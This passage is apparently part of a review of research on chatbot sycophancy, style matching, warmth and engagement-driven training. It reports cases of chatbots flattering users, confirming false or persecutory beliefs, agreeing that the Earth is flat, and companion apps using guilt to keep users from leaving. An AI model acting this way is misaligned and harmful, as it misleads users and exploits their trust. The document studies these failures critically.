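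Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for trust in the adviser's integrity, where a warm tone reduced the benefit of endorsement by 0.57 points. If the regression was set up in the usual way, the benefit was 0.61 points with a neutral tone and 0.04 with a warm one.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read other people's conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. Readers who saw more excitement tended to view the chatbot favourably, and those who saw more obsequiousness tended to view it unfavourably. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Readers may spot flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else, so users themselves could be more forgiving.

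In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested validation and facts separately, with some chatbots presenting facts about the topic and others only validating or challenging the user. People's enjoyment of the conversation came from the validation, while their more extreme and certain attitudes came from one-sided facts. A chatbot might therefore keep much of the enjoyment and do less harm by acknowledging why someone holds a view and then giving the evidence on both sides. This would be harder in a personal quarrel, where the validation itself may lead people to think they behaved well.

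### Mistakes that users do not notice

These trust ratings alone don't show over-trust, because political opinions and private quarrels rarely have a correct answer to compare the ratings with. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task that has correct answers. They asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each program. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The two were designed to behave alike when a student had no misconception.

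Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. They spent 47% of their working time over-relying on unhelpful advice from the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," one student said after a long, failed attempt to run irrelevant code.

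Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They noticed that the corrective one offered more alternative ideas, and felt they had made more progress with it. But only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, and many who noticed some difference attributed it to how they had phrased their questions. The gap in performance is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because a model with access to the solutions identified the students' misconceptions for both chatbots, whereas an ordinary chatbot may not detect a user's mistakes.

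Agreement can also mislead people who reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a guessing game to explain how. A player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to guess the rule behind them. The true rule is "all even numbers", but the player suspects "even numbers going up by two". An agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, which fits both rules, so it doesn't reveal the player's mistake.

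Suppose that 10 possible sequences fit the player's narrow rule and 100 fit the true one. A player who assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the sequences allowed by the true rule should see each matching example as ten times more likely under the narrow rule. So after n examples,

odds on the narrow rule = starting odds × (100 / 10)ⁿ

A player who starts at even odds becomes 91% sure of the narrow rule after one example and 99% sure after two. The arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot chose the examples to fit the player's guess, so they aren't evidence of which rule is true.

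Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, and analysed the final guesses of 504. Of the people whose model was given no instructions on choosing examples, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic. When the chatbot was told to praise players but given no instructions about its examples, 11.8% found the rule, so they did no worse than players with the unmodified model. The harm seems to come mainly from how the chatbot selects evidence, which is harder to spot than praise.

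People lose trust in a chatbot when they notice it agreeing with something false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), an early study of 100 people, participants whose chatbot agreed with false claims relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards. Some ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) likewise complained that its feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position, though others found the validation helpful. The people in both studies had noticed the sycophancy, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair".

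One experiment labelled the same advice as coming from either an AI or a human. Participants trusted the advice less when it was labelled as AI, but being told they were right influenced them just as much.

When a chatbot agrees with people, they are more satisfied, trust it more, feel better understood and are more inclined to use it again. But agreement can also leave them more certain than the evidence warrants, less willing to make amends and less likely to discover a mistake. Users often notice flattery but fail to notice that the chatbot is agreeing with them, particularly when they don't know the right answer.

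Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the unmodified chatbot more than the objective one, even though it was less accurate in factual tests. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective chatbot finished with 82% of its answers correct and the unmodified one with 60%. But participants rated trust after discussing policy and never saw the factual tests, so this doesn't show that they would knowingly accept less accurate answers.

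### When the user is right

A chatbot should agree with a user who has reasoned well, and there is no harm in the user enjoying that agreement. It is sycophantic if it would have agreed even if the user had reasoned badly. Bo and colleagues came closest to capturing this distinction, because their chatbots differed from each other only when the student was mistaken.

The experiments on personal conflicts are harder to interpret. In the imagined disputes, forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so there was some basis for calling greater self-righteousness a mistake. In the live chats, people described their own conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. Some of those who became more willing to apologise after talking to the critical chatbot may not have been in the wrong.

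Disagreement can also persuade people of things that are false. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position whichever side of the question it argued. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users of the objective chatbot moved further towards rejecting the policy statements than users of the unmodified one, though the researchers caution that this is not necessarily movement towards a correct view. Users of the objective chatbot were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinion (13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified chatbot). Whether that was an improvement depends on how good their reasons for the opinion were.

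In the guessing game, only 14.1% of players found the rule with a chatbot that always contradicted them, about half the rate for players given random examples. However, more people dropped out of the random condition, which may have inflated its success rate. A chatbot that tries to contradict a guess still chooses its examples according to that guess. A counterexample such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up by two" but fits "going up in equal steps", so the player can move from one wrong rule to another.

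More critical feedback did not clearly improve people's work. In a second experiment, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write emails and revise them with a chatbot's advice. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 among those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The emails were simple, so there may have been little to improve.

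Even accurate disagreement helps only if the user accepts it. One student in Bo and colleagues' study was sure that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The corrective chatbot rightly said it was. The student ignored the suggested fix and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability because it had disagreed.

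## Experiments on matching the user's way of writing

Matching a user's way of writing tests the effect of similarity alone better than agreeing with them does, because it doesn't imply that they are right. Users are also probably less likely to notice it than other forms of similarity, so they would find it hard to guard against any effect on their trust.

### How researchers measure a match

The simplest measure is the percentage of distinct words in a reply that also appear in the message before it. Comparing sentence structure takes more work, because software has to analyse the grammar first. For example, "I'll send you the link" has the same structure as "I'll give you the file", but a different structure from "I'll send the link to you", even though the meaning is the same.

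Psychologists more often compare function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "you" that people use without much thought. For each category of function word,

match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the percentages of each writer's words that belong to the category. The match is 1 if both writers use the category equally often and 0 if only one of them uses it at all. Researchers usually average nine categories, including personal pronouns, articles and conjunctions, and call the result language style matching.

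Suppose a user writes, "I was up late with the baby and I am tired." The table compares two possible replies on three of the nine categories, to keep the sums short.

| Measure | "Late nights with a baby leave every parent tired." | "You need a rest, and I hope you get one soon." |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the message | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Match in personal pronouns | 0 | 0.80 |
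| Match in articles | 0.90 | 1 |
| Match in conjunctions | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three categories | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The user's message has two personal pronouns in 11 words (18.2%) and the reply on the right has three in 11 (27.3%), so their score for pronouns is 1 − 9.1 / 45.5 = 0.80. The reply on the left repeats more of the user's words, but the one on the right matches the user's use of function words much more closely. The reply on the right is also kinder, but neither measure takes kindness into account.

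Two people can get a high similarity score without either one adapting to the other. They may have written alike from the start, or may use the same words because they are discussing the same thing. To detect adaptation, researchers need a comparison, such as replies from unrelated conversations.

### Chatbots that match without being told to

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, made this comparison for 16 open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They had a model take over one of the two speakers from the sixth turn of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They asked it only to continue the conversation, without mentioning style. Then they compared its lines with those of the speaker it replaced and with random lines from the same collection.

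Testing 16 models on three collections gave 48 comparisons. In 41 of them, the model shared significantly more words with the preceding turn than random lines did. In 38, it shared significantly more than the original speaker had. The models also tended to match the length of the other speaker's turns, but the researchers had capped replies at 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, so no model could answer a short question with several paragraphs, as chatbots often do.

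The results for function words were less clear, partly because a model can score well by leaving words out. In one dialogue, a customer buying flowers says, "I will take ten." The human reply, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?", contains the quantifier "some". The largest Llama model wrote, "Do you want them delivered?", which counts as the closer match because neither it nor the customer's sentence has a quantifier. Blevins and colleagues found that the model used too few quantifiers whether or not the other speaker had just used one, so it wasn't adapting to the speaker.

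Models given the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant generally matched less than models without it, although they repeated more names. The models' lines also tended to resemble the earlier lines of the character they had taken over more than the other speaker's, much as people's lines resemble their own earlier ones. Blevins and colleagues suspect that all of this comes from learning to continue a text in a consistent style, not from anything like the social motives in accommodation theory. They cite a 2025 study by Kandra, Demberg and Koller in which GPT-4o agents talking to each other also converged in sentence structure.

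The dialogues were already written, so nobody was reacting to the models, and the largest model had only 70 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot will match its user's wording to some extent even if its developer never intended it to. Experimenters may therefore find it hard to make a chatbot that doesn't match at all.

### Users hardly follow the chatbot's style

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people match a chatbot's way of writing. In the study, 312 people in the United States tried to find an embassy on a map of an invented city by questioning NAVI, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. They were randomly assigned to a version of NAVI that was either warm and encouraging or brief and curt. Another 158 people followed written directions without a chatbot.

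Users wrote in much the same way to both versions. Those with the friendly NAVI did not write longer or noticeably more positive messages. The researchers used software that scores the similarity of two writing styles, regardless of topic, from −1 to 1. The two groups of users scored 0.99 when compared with each other. When each group was compared with the version it had talked to, the score was −0.25 for the friendly NAVI and −0.36 for the direct one.

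Users did match NAVI in certain kinds of words. The more numbers NAVI used, the more its user tended to use (ρ = 0.39), and the same was true of personal pronouns (ρ = 0.31) and words related to work (ρ = 0.43). But someone who is told that the church is four blocks away will probably write "four" when checking the directions, so the task could produce much of this matching. The correlations also don't show who was following whom, since language models pick up their users' words.

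The chats lasted eight minutes at most and had a practical goal, which gave little opportunity to adopt someone's manner. Longer or more personal conversations could produce different results. The quality of the replies could also matter. Blevins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhatt and Rios in which people adapted more to chatbots whose answers were relevant.

### Friendliness, success and doing without a chatbot

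Users were more satisfied with the friendly NAVI, giving it an average of 101.9 on a questionnaire scored from 19 to 133, compared with 95.9 for the direct version (d of about 0.36). They were also more likely to find the embassy (76% compared with 62%). The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 4 to 24 percentage points.

The friendly chatbot's higher success rate may be due to extra help rather than warmth. Both chatbots had the same route, but Derner and colleagues told the friendly one to go through the directions again, patiently, if the user became confused. They gave the direct one no such instruction and told it not to suggest any clarification. This difference alone could have led more people to the right building.

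People who had written directions instead of a chatbot did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that questioning a chatbot and reading its answers takes effort that isn't worthwhile for a simple map task. Another explanation is that the written directions included every detail, such as that the correct church was the tallest one and the correct castle had four towers. NAVI was instructed to reveal these details only when asked, so its users could go wrong by failing to ask. The comparison shows that a chatbot that withholds information is worse than a complete set of directions, but it is weak evidence against chatbots in general.

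People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied with the conversation than people who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find it, perhaps because they relied on NAVI and checked the map less, though the experiment didn't test this. Users who enjoy a chatbot's style may therefore not notice when it has failed to help them.

None of this shows that people like a chatbot to write as they do. NAVI's style was fixed, and its users mostly didn't change their own writing to match it, so the friendly version was more popular even though it didn't write like them.

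### A chatbot that copied its users

Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested mirroring directly by having 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one style, which its prompt described as "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot. If a user wrote informally, for example, the chatbot might be told to be casual and social. The researchers didn't tell users about any of this.

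Users preferred the chatbot with a fixed style. They were less satisfied with the adaptive one (d = 0.35, p = 0.009) and found it less personal (p = 0.046) and less like a living being (p = 0.022). They even thought it adapted to them less, rating its adaptation 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.14 for the fixed-style chatbot.

Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox. They propose that the adaptive chatbot's manner shifted from one reply to the next, so it didn't come across as a single character. In accommodation theory, too, a speaker who adjusts too much can put the listener off. Brandt and Wang's explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test whether instability caused the low ratings.

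The paradox looks smaller because, on average, the two chatbots matched their users' function words equally well. The fixed-style chatbot evidently did this unprompted, as Blevins and colleagues' results suggest it would. The adaptive chatbot was better only at keeping up the match, by 0.006 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1. After ten turns, the gap would be 0.06, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

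So the experiment compared two chatbots that wrote about equally like their users on this measure, one of which was also given new instructions about its tone before every reply. The results are evidence against that method of mirroring, at least with a small model, but not against writing like the user in general.

The evidence against the method is modest. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes. The strictest correction for that many tests would have required p below about 0.007, and none of the three results meets that threshold. Enjoyment also showed no clear effect. The items "I enjoyed interacting with the chatbot" and "Interacting was fun" were part of the engagement scale, where the difference between the styles could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

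Brandt and Wang cite a 2019 study by Hoegen and colleagues that was more favourable to matching. In it, an agent that matched the user's conversational style seemed more trustworthy, particularly to people with a considerate, less involved style. If that is right, matching may affect trust more than enjoyment for some users.

### Letting users decide

Brandt and Wang also varied how much control users had over the chatbot's appearance. A third saw no picture, a third picked one of seven ready-made animals, and a third wrote a description, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", for an image model to draw. Users who described their own picture felt more rapport than those who picked one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5, p = 0.013).

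Brandt and Wang conclude that creating something gave users a sense of ownership. But neither the people who created an animal nor those who picked a ready-made one differed significantly in rapport from those who saw no picture, whose average presumably fell in between. Picking an animal may therefore have lowered rapport as much as creating one raised it. People who had picked an animal were also more likely to talk about the AI system itself. Such conversations tended to have the lowest rapport, though that link was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

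More importantly, these users shaped a picture, and nobody in the experiment could choose how the chatbot wrote. The case for giving users control over its style therefore rests more on argument than on data. Brandt and Wang recommend a "style dial", a visible sign that the chatbot is adapting, and a way to switch the mimicry off. They would also limit how far the style can change from one turn to the next. In the study by Derner and colleagues, the friendly NAVI seemed to help women more than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. They warn against assigning styles by gender and would also let people choose for themselves.

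The best argument for a visible setting is that it lets users know why the chatbot sounds like them. Someone who has set a chatbot to "casual" has no reason to take the resemblance as a sign of shared outlook or good judgement. If the chatbot mirrors their style without telling them, they may draw that conclusion. Blevins and colleagues expect people to trust a model more when it adapts as a person would, even if it is unreliable at the task.

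A style setting would not, however, affect whether the chatbot agrees too readily, and some users would presumably choose the most flattering manner available. To find out whether choosing a style is pleasant in itself, researchers could match each person who sets one with another person who receives the same style without asking for it. Any difference in enjoyment between the two would come from the choice.

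### Being understood

People may enjoy a chatbot that resembles them mainly because it seems to understand them. If so, similarity is only one way to give that impression. Suppose a user says that a party wore them out. A chatbot that answers "I hate parties too" claims to be similar but shows little interest. It could instead answer, "I'd have loved it, but three hours of small talk after a week like yours sounds exhausting." Here the chatbot claims to be different from the user but shows that it has taken in what they said, which psychologists call responsiveness.

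*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 163 people each talked about whatever they liked with one of three versions of a chatbot. One was warm and empathetic, another was factual and avoided warmth, and the third had its default manner. People felt closer to the warm chatbot than to either of the others, and found it more empathetic and more human. According to PsyPost, the chats lasted eight minutes, the participants were mostly young Italians, and the default and factual versions had similar results.

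In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot also asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, taken from an exercise psychologists use to make strangers feel close. The warm style had the same benefits as before. Personal questions led people to reveal more about themselves, and people who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive and felt closer to it. PsyPost reports that personal questions brought people closer to the chatbot only by getting them to reveal more.

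There is good evidence for the effect of the warm style because the researchers assigned each person a style, but the steps from disclosure to closeness are less certain because they are based on people's ratings of a single conversation.

Telari and colleagues produced closeness without tailoring the chatbot to anyone, so closeness doesn't require a match with the individual user. Their results don't quite rule out an effect of similarity, though. Most people describe themselves as agreeable, as Rahman and Desai's participants did, so a warm chatbot will resemble most users more than a factual one does.

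*Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, by Folk, Yu and Dunn, provides further evidence that responsiveness matters. In the study, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, and the partner responded either supportively or less supportively. The response affected how people felt afterwards, but their belief about the partner did not. Kleinert and colleagues did find that labelling a partner as AI slightly reduced closeness to the partner, but they did not measure people's own feelings. If it matters so little whether a partner is human, similarity to the user in temperament or phrasing may not matter much either. This is only a guess, because Folk and colleagues did not vary how similar the partner was to the user.

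Responsiveness could also explain some of the results that seem to favour similarity. In Castiello and colleagues' experiment, people felt both more similar to the chatbot that mirrored their personality and better understood by it, and either feeling could have come first. People's greater satisfaction with the friendly NAVI is also ambiguous, because the questionnaire included statements such as "NAVI showed me that they understood what I said".

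The same doubt applies to a link between language matching and mental health. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial with Afghan women, 40 of whom talked to a chatbot. The more closely a woman's function words matched the chatbot's, the more her anxiety and depression scores tended to fall (r = −0.35). Emotional support could explain this whole correlation, because the researchers had told one of their two chatbots to be a supportive listener, and that chatbot matched its users more closely and its users improved more.

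## What deployed chatbots show when approval and use are rewarded

In experiments, researchers decide how much a chatbot agrees with people, but users help decide this for chatbots on the market, because companies train new versions on what users rate highly and what keeps them talking.

### How approval becomes training

A developer first records what people liked, either by asking them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by inferring it from whether they reply again or come back another day. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these reactions to any reply. Finally, the chatbot generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

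Developers usually combine several scores when training a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. The weight of each score affects how the chatbot behaves.

This process can produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees, even if nobody wants one. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users in half of its replies and challenges them in the other half. Users approve of 55% of the agreeing replies and 45% of the challenging ones. If each round of training makes the two kinds of reply more or less common in proportion to their approval, then

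odds of agreeing after n rounds = starting odds × (55 / 45)ⁿ

The chatbot agrees 55% of the time after one round and 98% after 20, even though users like agreement no more than they did at the start. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots and found that real preferences for agreement can be stronger than this.

Scoring replies for accuracy can curb the habit of agreeing. Suppose the user is wrong in all these conversations, and the accuracy score favours challenging replies by 1.3 to 1. The odds of agreeing are then multiplied by 1.22 / 1.3 = 0.94 in each round, so they shrink. If the developer gives accuracy less weight, and it favours challenging replies by only 1.14 to 1, the odds of agreeing grow by 7% a round.

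| Rounds of training | Approval only | Approval and a strong accuracy score | Approval and a weak accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% | 59% |
| 10 | 88% | 35% | 67% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of replies that agree with the mistaken user. Real training is more complicated, but there too a modest change in weights can make such agreement become more common when it would otherwise have declined.

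### An early attempt to reward engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research chose chatbot replies to keep users talking in an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model on 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply and a record of what the user did next, to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. They left the chatbot itself unchanged. It wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

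This kind of selection can work faster than gradual training. If each of four candidate replies has a 50% chance of agreeing with the user, and the reward model scores agreement even slightly higher, the user sees a challenge only when all four candidates are challenges. That happens one time in 16, so about 94% of the replies users see agree with them.

The researchers compared three reward models with no reward model at all, giving each version its own group of new users for 30 days.

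| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to 13. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between the first two is unlikely to be due to chance.

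Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, but they report no test of this. Conversation length also depended on more than the content of replies, since a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The researchers did not examine whether the winning replies agreed with users or resembled them. The paper is the company's own and is unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

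### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

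The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes involving the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The same thing happens in the last column of the toy example. However, the company called its explanation an early assessment and describes no test that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

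Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. The company was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

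The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. If training on approval makes a chatbot too agreeable, the fault will tend to look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and offer users a choice of default personalities.

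These steps did not end agreeable behaviour in chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbot conversations across 30 tasks on nine-point scales for agreement and flattery. On average, the conversations scored above the midpoint on both scales, towards agreement and flattery. Such a score isn't always a fault, since some users may have been right.

### Missing a chatbot

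Users had the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for only a few days. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

The protests are evidence that people were attached to GPT-4o, but not that they liked it for resembling them. They may have missed its warmth, its familiar manner or the routine of talking to it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recount in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that users of the companion app Replika also reported reactions like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay. Those users had lost something the chatbot did with them, and the loss had no obvious connection to whether it resembled them.

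Some people value agreement itself. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that users complained when ChatGPT became colder. A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic may therefore take away something people relied on, even if the chatbot's advice improves.

### What people approve of in real conversations

The largest study of such patterns, led by the AI company Anthropic, covered the company's own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it direct personal decisions in ways that didn't reflect the user's own values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential".

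Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The 0.076% figure for severe cases is uncertain because, when cases are this rare, even a low error rate can distort the count. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two thirds of the conversations it flagged as severe would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and they warn against treating the rates as precise.

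When Claude misled people, it most often did so by validating what they already believed, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users typically asked for validation, received it and built further claims on it. This is an extreme form of opinion mirroring, in which the chatbot repeats the user's belief with more certainty.

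To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk, as did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was much lower where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but this is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of those cases by expressions of regret.

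The comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour led to the approval. Few people rate their conversations, and those who want reassurance may rate more generously than those who want their code to work. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which makes that explanation less likely. But they could not observe how the same person would have rated a reply that challenged them.

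They also tested whether approval would carry over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and selected the replies preferred by a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. These were about as disempowering as the rest. Training on human preferences therefore need not make a chatbot more sycophantic, but training with a neutral preference model won't make an already sycophantic chatbot less so.

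*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people whose use of chatbots had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. The histories contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy. This figure overstates how often they flattered people, because one of the signs was summarising what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which is clearer evidence of flattery. In one, a chatbot described a user's idea as the kind that becomes worth billions.

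The chatbots also mirrored affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. After either of them expressed it, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Moore and colleagues leave open whether expressing romantic interest kept people talking or people already absorbed in a long conversation were more likely to express it. Because everyone in the sample had come to harm, the study can't show how often similar conversations end well.

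### Why people stay and why they return

Users choose their chatbots and then shape them, which makes records of use hard to interpret. People who like agreement may pick an agreeable companion and tell it to be supportive. If they also tend to talk for hours, agreement and long use will be correlated in the logs even if neither causes the other.

A company can avoid this problem by assigning users to versions at random. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a general-purpose chatbot. For 18 days, about half had a warm, empathetic version and the rest had a concise, neutral one, both running on the same model. People with the warm version exchanged 24.2% more messages and started 8.1% more sessions.

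The effects varied with how people began. The warm version increased later sessions by 49.4% among people whose first message was social and by 12.2% among those who began with a task. It had no clear effect on the task group's first session. With the warm version, people who began by asking for knowledge exchanged 15.9% more messages in the first session and had the chatbot create 18.7% more files, so at least some of their extra conversation was productive. Social users also talked more in the first session but did not produce significantly more.

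This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how much people use it, but everyone in a group got the same manner, so it doesn't show whether likeness to the user matters. The researchers also designed the warm version to be "more engaging", so it may have used ways of keeping a conversation going that have little to do with warmth. One of the researchers works for the company behind Agnes.

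Companion apps use many methods that can prolong conversations. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with a question. "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me," one said. Another user told his companion that he felt low, and its reply made him feel better. It then asked him to describe the feeling, when he might otherwise have stopped. His extra messages would look the same in the logs whether he welcomed the question or felt obliged to answer it.

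De Freitas and colleagues found a clearer case of engagement without enjoyment. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations on six companion apps and say goodbye after a few exchanges. In 37% of cases the companion answered with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, tactics like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

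A reward model that counts only further messages would score these goodbyes highly. Return visits can also be a misleading measure of enjoyment. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Claude conversations showing moderate or severe reliance involved people with no working support from others. One person asked whether to shower or eat first. Someone in that position may use a chatbot all day without enjoying it. Finding out whether the chatbot is adding to the dependence requires research that follows people over time.

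Long sessions and frequent visits may not go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users who had the longest conversations with Zo, an earlier chatbot, had fewer conversations. Part of this may be a statistical effect. Someone who visited once and talked for two hours has a very high average session length, whereas a regular visitor's long and short sessions even out, so the users with the highest averages will include many who came only once or twice.

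### What warmth costs in accuracy

If warmth increases use, companies have a reason to train for it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured how such training can affect a chatbot's answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

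The warm models' error rates were higher on all four sets of questions, by amounts ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, with an average of 7.43. The article's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions, though the gap widened when users revealed something about themselves or their beliefs.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
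|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

One user in the tests felt down and thought that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, while the warm one said it was sorry the user felt down and agreed that the Earth was flat. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026), most models asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

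Sycophancy explains only part of the warm models' extra errors. Their error rate was 7.43 points higher even when users had expressed no opinion, and the gap grew by about 3.6 points when users stated a false belief. Warm training seems to have made the models less accurate in general, as well as more likely to agree with the user.

After training for warmth, only the smallest model did noticeably worse on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training did not make the models less capable generally. Three models retrained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, which shows that the retraining itself did not cause the drop in accuracy. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it reduced accuracy by less,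 and less consistently.

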